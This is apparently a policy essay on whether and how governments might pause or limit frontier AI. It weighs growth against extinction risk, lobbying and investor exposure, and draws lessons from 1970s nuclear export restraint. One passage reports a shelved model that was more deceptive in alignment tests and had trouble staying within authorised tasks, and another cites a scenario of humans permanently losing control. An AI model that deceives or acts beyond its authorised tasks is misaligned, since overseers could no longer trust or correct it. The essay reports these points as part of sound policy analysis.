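In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones of Stanford imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction each year. He asks how long society should run it. Surveys and wage data suggest that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Call this multiple v. Society should continue as long as the growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk:

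10 percent > 1 percent × v

Society should therefore stop once v reaches 10. As people grow richer they value their lives more relative to further consumption, so v rises, but how fast depends on how much they enjoy extra wealth. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, then:

v = 6 + ln(c) = 10, so c = 55

Reaching that level takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, then:

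v = 7c − 1 = 10, so c = 1.57

Society would stop after about four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4 percent. The assumption about how much people value extra wealth therefore changes the acceptable risk almost eightfold. Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI would help them live longer, because they would then be weighing some lives against others.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. If well-being levels off as wealth grows, and does so as quickly as most economists think, a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly every scenario unless it was almost completely safe. The paper concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety, even under the assumption that led Jones to accept a one-in-three risk.

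Jones's value of life also gives a rough test for a delay. If a delay permanently lowered consumption by some percentage, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by at least a sixth of that percentage:

90-day wait at the IMF's rate: 0.125 ÷ 6 = 0.02 percentage points

Five-year freeze at Goldman's rate: 7.5 ÷ 6 = 1.25 percentage points

Five-year freeze at the fastest rate: 30 ÷ 6 = 5 percentage points

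A 90-day delay would be justified if it removed even a 1-in-5,000 risk of extinction. This calculation treats the lost income as permanent and ignores future generations, and both assumptions make a delay harder to justify.

Waiting reduces the risk only if people learn something useful in the meantime. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this kind of learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology spreads through the economy sector by sector. It may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors can't go back once they have adopted it. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt it gradually. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, a more productive technology may even need to be adopted more slowly. Their result depends on harm being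 hard to reverse. It supports slower deployment in sensitive sectors more directly than a freeze on research, which would let existing AI models keep spreading.

Gan focuses instead on how much protection safety research provides. He takes his starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an 18-month rush to AI that outperforms top human experts carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that chance to 40 percent. That requires each month of safety research at the usual level to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger.

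One policy in his model devotes all computing power to safety research for a year, then resumes development while still using every spare chip for safety research. Even if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than he assumes, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. But customers get no AI services for two and a half years and lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. If the research is as productive as he assumes, a version with seven and a half months of preparation reduces that loss to 4.1 percent. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy can both keep the danger under his chosen ceiling and finish within a year of the original schedule.

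The 75 percent figure is much higher than most estimates. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, for a differently worded question. If a 12-month pause had the effect he assumes, it would lower a 5 percent risk to about 2 percent. If losing control is as bad as extinction, that 3-point reduction is more than the 1.2 points needed to justify a year's delay at the fastest growth rate in the table. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the pause would reduce the risk by about 0.4 points, which would still justify the delay at Goldman's growth rate but not at the fastest one.

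A year's delay can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, provided safety research is reasonably productive, which nobody has measured. The case for a pause is also weaker if companies use their researchers' chips to serve customers instead, because in Gan's model safety knowledge then grows at half its usual speed.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

A country that stopped alone would have to consider its rivals as well as its own lost growth. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country's frontier halted, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. On that estimate, the leader would keep some of its lead through a 90-day wait but lose it during a five-year freeze. Gan treats the year as a fixed limit and does not model how the rival might respond, for example by speeding up.

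A country that paused alone might lose less economically than the delay table implies, because its businesses could buy a rival's better models, or download them if the rival made them public. Its own AI companies would still lose customers and profits, and its government would depend on a competitor for an important technology. The safety benefit would also shrink, because if two countries' projects were equally dangerous and only one stopped, at least half the danger would remain.

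Foreigners would bear some of the cost even if only the United States stopped. Investors around the world own American technology shares, and Georgieva warns that losses on AI assets could spread through those holdings. Within the United States, the richest 10% of households own close to 90% of household-owned shares and would take most of the direct loss. Others would be affected by lower spending, fewer construction jobs and, if banks got into trouble, scarcer credit.

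If the United States and China stopped together, neither would fall behind the other, and risk would fall much more. But more of the economic cost would fall on countries outside the agreement. The two countries account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, according to Kurtenbach, so suppliers would have few other customers. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) names South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand among the countries whose growth forecasts have risen because of AI hardware. According to 凤凰网, South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier. These suppliers would lose much less under a freeze that let companies keep building data centres to serve customers than under a joint halt to the buildout.

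Countries that neither build AI nor supply its equipment would lose future growth too. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth each year, the IMF's figure, a one-year joint freeze would lower world output by about 0.5 percent, or roughly $600 billion a year, until developers caught up. These countries would also be safer if the freeze worked, but they might have preferred a different balance between growth and risk. The United States and China could compensate suppliers for cancelled orders, much as governments that close a market compensate farmers. It would be much harder to compensate a country that stopped alone and lost its lead.

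## How do private firms and investors affect a government's willingness to accept limits?

A government that limits AI faces more opponents because the industry is privately owned, and outside investment keeps adding more. But the industry doesn't oppose every limit, and several of its leaders have backed slowing down together. Its campaign money also achieved little in the November 2026 elections, when local voters voted for restrictions on data centres almost everywhere they had the choice. The White House, which treats the industry as a national asset, has been at least as large an obstacle to limits as the companies.

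### Who owned the technology

The US government owned nuclear technology before any company did, and early nuclear utilities depended on the government for permission, fuel and insurance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of fissile material and of nearly all the plants that made it. A second act in 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence, but they had to lease their fuel from the government until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. Companies also feared that one accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, with the government covering $500 million and private insurers the rest.

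The US government kept control of uranium enrichment, the most sensitive step, for longer than any other, and sold its enrichment business only in 1998. Few shareholders lost money when presidents accepted limits on nuclear weapons.

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts this history with AI, where private companies lead development while people are still discovering the risks. Participants at a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) thought this left the US government with limited direct influence over the technology. They put the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion, all of it public money, and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion, most of it private.

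Limits met resistance even under state ownership, because government employees also had work to protect. In 1957 the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, urged President Eisenhower to continue nuclear testing, arguing that it would lead to bombs with almost no fallout. But a president can overrule a government laboratory or cut its budget. A president usually needs authority from Congress to stop a private company, which can go to court or campaign against the politicians responsible. CNAS warns that the government would lose more of its power if one AI provider became too big to fail.

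### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported. These are small sums for companies with so much at stake. Compare the three companies' lobbying with the $840 billion a year that Furman estimates Americans are spending on data centres and their equipment:

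$7.5 million × 4 = $30 million a year

$30 million ÷ $840 billion = 0.004 percent

The industry could clearly afford to lobby much harder if Congress seriously considered a cap.

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter rules on political spending, counts over $180 million in political contributions from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 elections. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

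The donors disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light rules and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

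The industry then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

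The money may still have bought some influence despite these defeats. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where it could win goodwill from politicians who were going to be in Congress anyway. The two networks were also fighting over ordinary regulation, so we can infer little from their campaigns about how the industry would respond to a cap on frontier models.

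### Savers, lenders and landlords

A limit could also harm people who have never thought of themselves as AI investors. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that a fall in the value of a few AI companies could reach index funds and retirement accounts. Suppose that someone has $200,000 in a pension, half of it in a fund that tracks the US stock market. The seven companies that led the AI boom make up about a quarter of that market:

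$200,000 × 0.5 × 0.25 = $25,000

If a saver has $25,000 of a $200,000 pension invested in AI companies, a limit on AI that cut those companies' value by a fifth would reduce the pension by $5,000, or 2.5 percent. Millions of voters might notice such a loss, though markets often fall by more for other reasons.

Savers' exposure to frontier AI will probably grow. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and both companies are moving towards selling shares to the public. Once they do, many index funds will buy their shares. A cap would hurt these two companies more than Google or Meta, which also earn money from advertising.

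Lenders and landlords are already heavily involved. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, outside investors would supply more than half of the nearly $3 trillion that Morgan Stanley expects the largest cloud companies to need through 2028. About $800 billion would come from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. The cloud companies also sold over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

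Hyperion, a $30 billion data centre for Meta, is an example. Meta sold 80 percent of its equity in the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, or 90 percent of the site's value. Meta will rent the site for up to 20 years from 2029, but can end the lease every four years. If it does, the joint venture will put the site up for sale, and Meta must make up any shortfall below a guaranteed price.

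Suppose that a cap led Meta to leave in 2033, when the guaranteed price was $20 billion, and the site sold for only $12 billion:

$20 billion − $12 billion = $8 billion owed by Meta

The lenders would be safe as long as Meta could pay, but a cap would affect all the big tenants at once. Many sites might come up for sale together, pushing prices down just as the companies that had guaranteed them were losing income. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the largest cloud companies have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion doesn't appear on their balance sheets.

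If Meta had paid for Hyperion with its own cash, its shareholders would have carried nearly all the risk. Outside finance gives other people a reason to worry about a cap. Columbia Business School's summary of Van Nieuwerburgh's work lists pension funds and property trusts among those with claims on data centres. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business adds securities issued by insurers. It notes that an institution holding technology shares, private credit, insurers' securities and property debt might consider itself diversified, even though all of them depend on demand for AI. A finance minister with no sympathy for AI companies might still oppose a cap in order to protect banks and pensions.

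But some of these investors could gain from a limit. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that if chip shortages held back construction, existing data centres could become more valuable because they would face less competition. A ban on new sites could have the same effect, so a lender to a finished data centre might welcome it, while investors in a half-built one would lose heavily. People who don't know their pension depends on data centres are also unlikely to lobby for them. Outside finance may therefore influence governments more through fear of a crash than through organised opposition to limits.

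### Tax revenue and national advantage

Tax revenue gives governments a stake in AI, but a weaker one than the size of the industry suggests. Data centres pay local property taxes, yet many states attract them by giving up other revenue. According to research cited in Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026), the cost of Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. Democrats there used the exemption as an argument against the industry. The federal government benefits less directly, by collecting more tax on capital gains and employees' share awards when technology shares rise.

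The Trump administration has a political stake in AI because it has bet its economic platform on the technology, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump also backed building more data centres (*Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, TechSpot, 2026) and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). That rejection ruled out, for the time being, a joint limit under which neither country would fall behind the other.

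Governments also treated nuclear weapons as national assets, so this attitude doesn't depend on private ownership. But private funding makes this attitude easier to hold, because investors pay for research that the government hopes will bring both economic growth and military strength.

### Why would a company ask for limits?

Many people who work in AI oppose attempts to slow it down, but a financial stake in the industry does not always produce resistance. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Many AI employees own shares in their companies, so some of the signatories were probably acting against their financial interests. The signatories were a minority of the industry's staff, and they asked for the means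 to slow down rather than for an immediate halt.

In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and his rivals Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Their agreement is more surprising than a statement from one company would have been, because their companies compete for the same customers and researchers. But backing the call does not commit them to any particular rule, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

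Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up sales for safety without a law requiring it, although customers might not have wanted such a model either. The decision delayed a product but did not stop OpenAI's research, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

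A company can sensibly want a limit for everyone that it would refuse to adopt alone. Suppose that two companies are each deciding whether to hold back their next model for three months:

- Waiting costs a company $1 billion in delayed sales.
- If only one company waits, it loses another $6 billion of business to its rival.
- Each company that waits makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth $2 billion to both companies.

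The table shows what the first company gains or loses, in billions of dollars, compared with neither waiting.

| | Rival releases | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company releases** | 0 | +8 |
| **Company waits** | −5 | +3 |

The company is better off releasing its model whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both release and gain nothing, although each would have gained $3 billion if both had waited. A law making both wait would solve the problem, but it would have to cover foreign competitors too, or the $6 billion of business might move abroad.

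AI companies can't easily agree among themselves to hold back products, because such an agreement may break antitrust law. CNAS recommends that the government clarify when they may coordinate on safety. American tobacco companies faced a similar difficulty in 1969, when they offered to jointly stop advertising on television but asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law.

### The charge of regulatory capture

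Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders were trying to shape the rules for their own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because safety rules often cost small companies proportionally more. If testing and reporting cost $50 million a year, they would take about 0.4 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, but half the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales.

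Leading AI companies could also profit from a shared limit, because they could spend less on the buildout without worrying that a rival would overtake them.

The charge that AI companies support regulation to protect their own position fits some rules better than others. Expensive tests and licences can keep new companies out of the market. A cap on capability would stop the leaders at the permitted level and let followers catch up, and a compulsory wait could also shrink the leaders' advantage. A company that wanted only to protect its position would have reason to support the tests and oppose the cap.

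Even if the largest companies supported limits for selfish reasons, their support would make it easier for a government to pass a law. But they would also influence the details, and might accept only limits that cost them little.

### Voters against data centres

Public opinion pushes governments in the opposite direction from most industry money. In November 2026, 41 local measures on data centres appeared on ballots in ten states, and voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, a sixth of what the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster would need, and five others banned data centres altogether. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

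Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants to pause new data centres, and during the campaign she called on the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, to do so. KFYI's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026) says the pause would last until the state legislature meets in January, while EconoTimes' *Texas Gov.-Elect Hinojosa Seeks Pause on New Data Center Construction* (2026) says it would last until lawmakers set statewide rules, which could take much longer.

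These votes are evidence that an economically important technology can face political limits. Residents turned down jobs and tax revenue because they were worried about electricity, water, noise and land. But those worries are mostly local, and a company that can't build in one town may build in another. A moratorium would also leave companies free to train better models on the chips they already have. CNAS also cautions that Americans have held mostly negative views of social media companies for years, yet Congress hasn't regulated them much more strictly.

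Nuclear power met similar opposition. In 1976 California banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law reserved nuclear safety for the national government, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because it accepted that the state had acted for economic reasons. Similarly, if Congress overrode states' AI safety laws, states might still be able to refuse data centres because of the cost of electricity.

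## What did nuclear exporters give up to slow proliferation in the 1970s?

Nuclear exporters gave up a few sales in the 1970s, mostly of plants that could produce bomb material, but kept selling reactors. The lost sales were tiny relative to the exporters' economies. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil, the only one that mattered to a whole industry, despite American pressure. The United States also deferred commercial reprocessing at home, when its companies had no working plant. American limits on selling AI chips to China have put more money at stake, but a country can refuse to sell a technology to a rival more easily than it can give up the technology itself.

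### Seven suppliers in London

India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 made the countries that exported reactors, fuel or fuel-cycle plants reconsider what they were selling. India had made the plutonium for the test in a research reactor supplied by Canada. A month later, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the reactor's heavy water had been "lousy" too.

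The test came at a bad time for anyone who wanted to restrict reactor sales. Oil prices had soared since the previous autumn, and many developing countries wanted reactors. American companies were also losing market share. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) reports that France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 percent in 1965–69 to 18 percent in 1975–79, while West Germany's rose from 7.5 to 20 percent. Both industries needed foreign orders, because the French home market was filling up and West German protesters were occupying reactor sites.

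In July 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium, which made it harder for the United States to slow proliferation. The Commission had commercial reasons, but allies that ran their reactors on American fuel began to doubt that the supply was reliable. This gave France and West Germany another reason to develop and sell their own enrichment and reprocessing technology.

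An existing committee of exporters had drawn up a list of equipment they would sell only under safeguards. But the list applied only to exporters in the NPT, and France had refused to sign the treaty, so any exporter that held back could lose the order to a French company. Kissinger therefore chose a small, secret meeting of the main suppliers over a large public conference, according to the documents in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London in April 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

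France attended on three conditions: the group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and its meetings would stay confidential. French diplomats didn't want poorer countries to see them in a cartel of nuclear "haves". When the Financial Times described the talks that October, officials worried that the leak would lose them French cooperation, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023), a summary of a British government file.

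The guidelines that the seven governments agreed on in November 1975 were modest. Exporters would sell the listed items only under safeguards, ask buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives, and show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Canada wanted to go further and require "full-scope" safeguards, under which a buyer would open all its nuclear plants to inspection, not just the imported ones. France refused, and Kissinger would not risk losing France as a member by supporting Canada. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members couldn't agree on what to do next. It resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had got.

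The guidelines did not apply to existing contracts, so an exporter gave up very little at first by joining the group. Governments had to fight over the most worrying contracts one at a time.

### South Korea gives up its plant

On 12 April 1975, less than two weeks before the London meeting, the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles contracted to build a reprocessing plant in South Korea. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) traces the deal to fears in Seoul that the United States might abandon South Korea. American intelligence agencies had already concluded that President Park Chung Hee had ordered a nuclear weapons programme.

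French officials told the Americans that they would not object if South Korea cancelled the sale, as long as the company recovered the $4 million it had spent so far. That figure comes from *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, which the two White House officials wrote for Kissinger in July 1975. It was not obvious who would pay even this small amount. Lodal and Elliott feared that Congress would regard a direct payment to France as buying it off, and they saw no reasonable way to compensate South Korea through aid.

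The United States had much more leverage over South Korea than over France. After South Korea refused in October to cancel its reprocessing plans, Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, advised Kissinger to warn it that going ahead would cost it $249 million in American credits for its next power reactor. That was about 62 times what the French company had spent. Kissinger approved a tougher approach, according to Lord and Miller (1975), in *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*. Habib and Lord did not propose threatening the military alliance, although Park surely knew he depended on it. According to Choi and Lee, he held out partly to get firmer promises of protection.

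Canada used its own reactor sale to put pressure on South Korea. It had already made ratifying the NPT a condition of the sale, and it now wanted an assurance that the reprocessing plant would not go ahead, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). South Korean officials asked why Japan could have such a plant when their country couldn't. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the border zone with North Korea. In January 1976 Seoul postponed the plant indefinitely, and on the 26th signed the agreement for the Canadian reactor, according to The Korea Times (2008).

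Exporters as a group benefited from the cancellation of the reprocessing plant, which was worth much less to any of them than the reactor market it endangered. Canada kept its sale, and Multinational Monitor (1982) reports that the American company Westinghouse won the next four South Korean reactor contracts. French salesmen discussed reactors with Seoul during the dispute, and France later sold South Korea two.

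### France abandons the Pakistani contract

The same French company had signed a contract in December 1974 to build a reprocessing plant at Chashma in Pakistan. The United States couldn't persuade this buyer to withdraw. India had just tested a bomb, and Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had repeatedly said in public that he would go ahead.

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing favoured restraint, but his prime minister, Jacques Chirac, and the French atomic energy commission wanted the exports. Sarkar writes that Giscard preferred buyers to cancel because, if Pakistan withdrew, the French state would not have to compensate its own industry and his opponents couldn't accuse him of giving in to Washington. When Kissinger came to Paris in August 1976 after lobbying in Pakistan, the French press attacked him for interfering.

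Chirac resigned later that month. Giscard then set up a council to supervise the commission's exports, and in December 1976 France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, but the contract with Pakistan still stood. France proposed redesigning the plant so that the plutonium would come out mixed with uranium. The mixture would have been less useful for bombs but still usable as reactor fuel. Pakistan refused, which made it harder to believe that the plant's purpose was purely civilian, and in 1978 France ended its cooperation.

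Cables published by the National Security Archive (2011) show that French officials would not put the cancellation in writing, partly for fear of the domestic opposition. André Jacomet, who advised the government on non-proliferation, hoped that selling Mirage fighter jets to Pakistan would answer the complaint that France was "losing business". Pakistan tried to use a contract for French trucks to revive the plant, but French diplomats refused to link the two.

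In the early 1990s France settled the dispute for 650 million francs, which Pakistan would receive as credits for buying goods from French companies, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 238-240 from FCO 177-540* (2023). The settlement was worth about $120 million, or less than 0.01 percent of French GDP.

France also received favours from the United States. In May 1976 Kissinger advised President Ford to let the American company Control Data sell France an advanced supercomputer for its nuclear weapons programme. He told Ford that this could make France more cooperative about stopping reprocessing exports. With the same aim, the administration decided to allow French reactor sales to the Soviet Union and to simplify the licensing of French reactors based on American designs.

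The sacrifice delayed Pakistan but didn't stop it. The French left behind an "empty shell" at Chashma, and Pakistan turned to centrifuges, buying the parts piecemeal in Europe and elsewhere. In the three years from November 1978, the United States sent other governments about 300 formal warnings, many of them about equipment with ordinary industrial uses that the suppliers' list didn't cover.

### West Germany keeps its Brazilian contract

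West Germany signed a much bigger agreement with Brazil on 27 June 1975, for eight reactors over 15 years plus enrichment and reprocessing plants. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) puts the total at about 12 billion marks, which made it the largest single export order in German history. Gall (1976), writing when the number of reactors was still uncertain, gave a range of $2 billion to $8 billion.

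West Germany wanted to sell Brazil centrifuge technology, but the technology's co-owners, Britain and the Netherlands, both vetoed the export. West Germany instead offered the jet nozzle, an unproven method that separates uranium isotopes by forcing gas around a tight curve.

The contract was small for the West German economy and very large for its nuclear industry. Spread over 15 years, and compared with a GDP of about 1,030 billion marks in 1975:

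12 billion marks ÷ 15 = 0.8 billion marks a year

0.8 ÷ 1,030 = 0.08 percent of GDP

But those eight reactors made up half the foreign orders West German companies had received since their first in 1968, according to the CIA's *The FRG-Brazil Nuclear Sale* (1977). The West German government had already invested $8 billion in the industry, which would stay unprofitable if it lost the order.

CIA analysts thought that if Brazil agreed to give up the enrichment and reprocessing plants and keep the reactors, the commercial loss would be "marginal". If West Germany withdrew the plants against Brazil's wishes, they thought Brazil would face strong pressure to cancel the reactors as well, since other suppliers would be eager to replace the Germans. It was technically easy to separate the safe part of the deal from the dangerous part, but whether the reactor sale would survive depended on Brazil,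 which had been attracted by the complete package.

American pressure also had commercial costs for the United States. In *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*, the embassy warned that US companies were unlikely to take part in joint ventures or sell new technology in Brazil. Kissinger was prepared to let Brazil master the fuel cycle in return for new non-proliferation commitments. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* attributes this partly to Brazil's importance as an ally and partly to American companies' interest in its nuclear business.

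President Carter, who took office in January 1977, pushed harder against West Germany's nuclear sale to Brazil, but Chancellor Helmut Schmidt announced in March that it would proceed. In June West Germany stopped offering reprocessing plants to new customers, which ended its plan to sell one to Iran, though it exempted the Brazilian contract.

Brazil's financial troubles then did more to shrink the programme than Carter had. The first of the eight reactors did not start up until 2000, and a second was still unfinished 25 years later. The jet nozzle never became a commercial success, and the large reprocessing plant was never built. Meanwhile, Brazil's navy secretly developed centrifuges. West Germany lost most of the business it had defended because of weak demand rather than restraint.

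### Canada breaks with India and Pakistan

Canada went further than any other exporter. It suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test and ended it for good in 1976. India had to finish a power reactor in Rajasthan that the two countries had been building together. A company that lost its Indian contract sued the Canadian government. By early 1977 Canada had also cut off nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan, whose only power reactor was Canadian, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023).

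A competitor soon tried to take some of the lost business. Canada and the United States had refused export licences for compressors that India wanted for a heavy water plant. In July 1975 West Germany approved their export by Borsig, a West Berlin company that made the same compressors under licence from the firm that had lost the order. Borsig refused to ask India for safeguards because it feared losing the contract. Sarkar describes how American diplomats then lobbied the West German government, where the economics ministry defended the sale and foreign ministry officials worried that Borsig would sue. West Germany suspended the sale in 1976 and tightened its export rules the following year, but Borsig kept pressing to deliver the compressors.

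Canada also risked trade with friendly countries. In 1977 it stopped shipping uranium to the European Community and Japan, some of its best customers, until they accepted stricter conditions. Sales resumed within about a year. Pierre Trudeau, the prime minister, had complained to Kissinger in 1975 about "crass business interests", which he said pressed to keep selling because they saw proliferation as insoluble.

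India completed the Rajasthan reactor itself and went on to build more of the same type. Canada's refusal slowed the Indian programme, but it also lost Canadian companies a market they never regained.

### What the United States gave up at home

The United States was asking its allies to stop selling reprocessing plants while its own companies still hoped to run their own. In October 1976 President Ford said the country should not go ahead with reprocessing until the world could control the risk of proliferation. President Carter deferred it indefinitely in April 1977.

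American companies had not yet made the business work. One plant, at West Valley in New York, had closed in 1972 after six years. General Electric had spent about $64 million on another in Illinois before deciding in 1974 that it couldn't operate. The deferral fell mainly on a third plant, at Barnwell in South Carolina, where the owners had spent roughly $250 million:

$250 million ÷ $2.1 trillion = 0.012 percent of one year's GDP

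President Reagan lifted the deferral of commercial reprocessing in 1981, but no company started reprocessing, and the Barnwell plant closed two years later. Its owners may have feared that another president would change the policy again, but they also had little reason to reprocess spent fuel while uranium was cheap. If the deferral had been holding back a valuable industry, somebody would probably have tried to revive it.

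Carter had less success with the Clinch River project in Tennessee, a reactor designed to produce more plutonium than it used. He tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it until 1983. Unlike at Barnwell, the government was already paying for the work, and members of Congress could protect the contracts and jobs that came with it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 required countries that wanted American nuclear supplies to accept full-scope safeguards. They also needed American consent before storing American material or passing it to anyone else, even if another supplier had delivered it. Industry representatives had warned that buyers offended by tighter controls would cancel their orders. At a conference in Iran in 1977, they and officials from developing countries attacked Carter's policy, which many of those countries thought broke the NPT's promise of access to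 peaceful technology.

Some buyers probably went elsewhere, but the effect is hard to measure because utilities almost everywhere were ordering fewer reactors. The US government also made exceptions when the rules threatened something it valued more. Carter let American fuel go to India's Tarapur power station even though India refused full-scope safeguards. He was also pressing West Germany to give up nuclear sales, and officials there saw a double standard.

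The American deferral of reprocessing did not persuade countries with working plants to follow. France and Britain expanded their reprocessing and sold the service to foreign utilities, and Japan started its own plant in 1977. The United States had hoped to set an example, but it was giving up an industry that had failed at home, while the other countries expected theirs to succeed.

### Why could exporters afford restraint?

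Having few suppliers made restraint much easier. Refusing a sale achieves little if the customer can buy the same plant elsewhere, and in the mid-1970s seven governments meeting together could cover most of the market. They still needed every important exporter to take part, which is why France could dictate so many of the terms. The number of possible suppliers also grew quickly once a buyer looked for ordinary industrial parts, as the dispute over Borsig's compressors showed.

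American leverage also mattered, but it varied by country. South Korea depended on the United States for protection, reactor loans and fuel. France wanted American computers and missile technology. Sarkar concludes that Washington had few such inducements to offer West Germany, whose many companies and ministries were harder to bargain with than France's state-controlled industry. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* compares the South Korean, Pakistani, Brazilian and Iranian cases and finds little reason for optimism about America's ability to dissuade such countries. That seems right for a determined buyer such as Pakistan, but the South Korean case shows that the United States could succeed when a country relied on it heavily.

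Weak demand for the dangerous plants, such as those for reprocessing, made it easier for exporters to give up selling them. Lodal and Elliott noted that South Korea's power industry would not need reprocessing for several years, and perhaps not for the foreseeable future. But weak demand for reactors made exporters more reluctant to lose orders. West Germany fought for the Brazilian order partly because it had so few others.

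Exporters also lost far less to non-proliferation than to political events unrelated to it. In the mid-1970s Iran ordered two power reactors from West Germany and two from France. The 1979 revolution, rather than any decision by the exporters to slow proliferation, stopped work on all four.

### Refusing to sell AI chips

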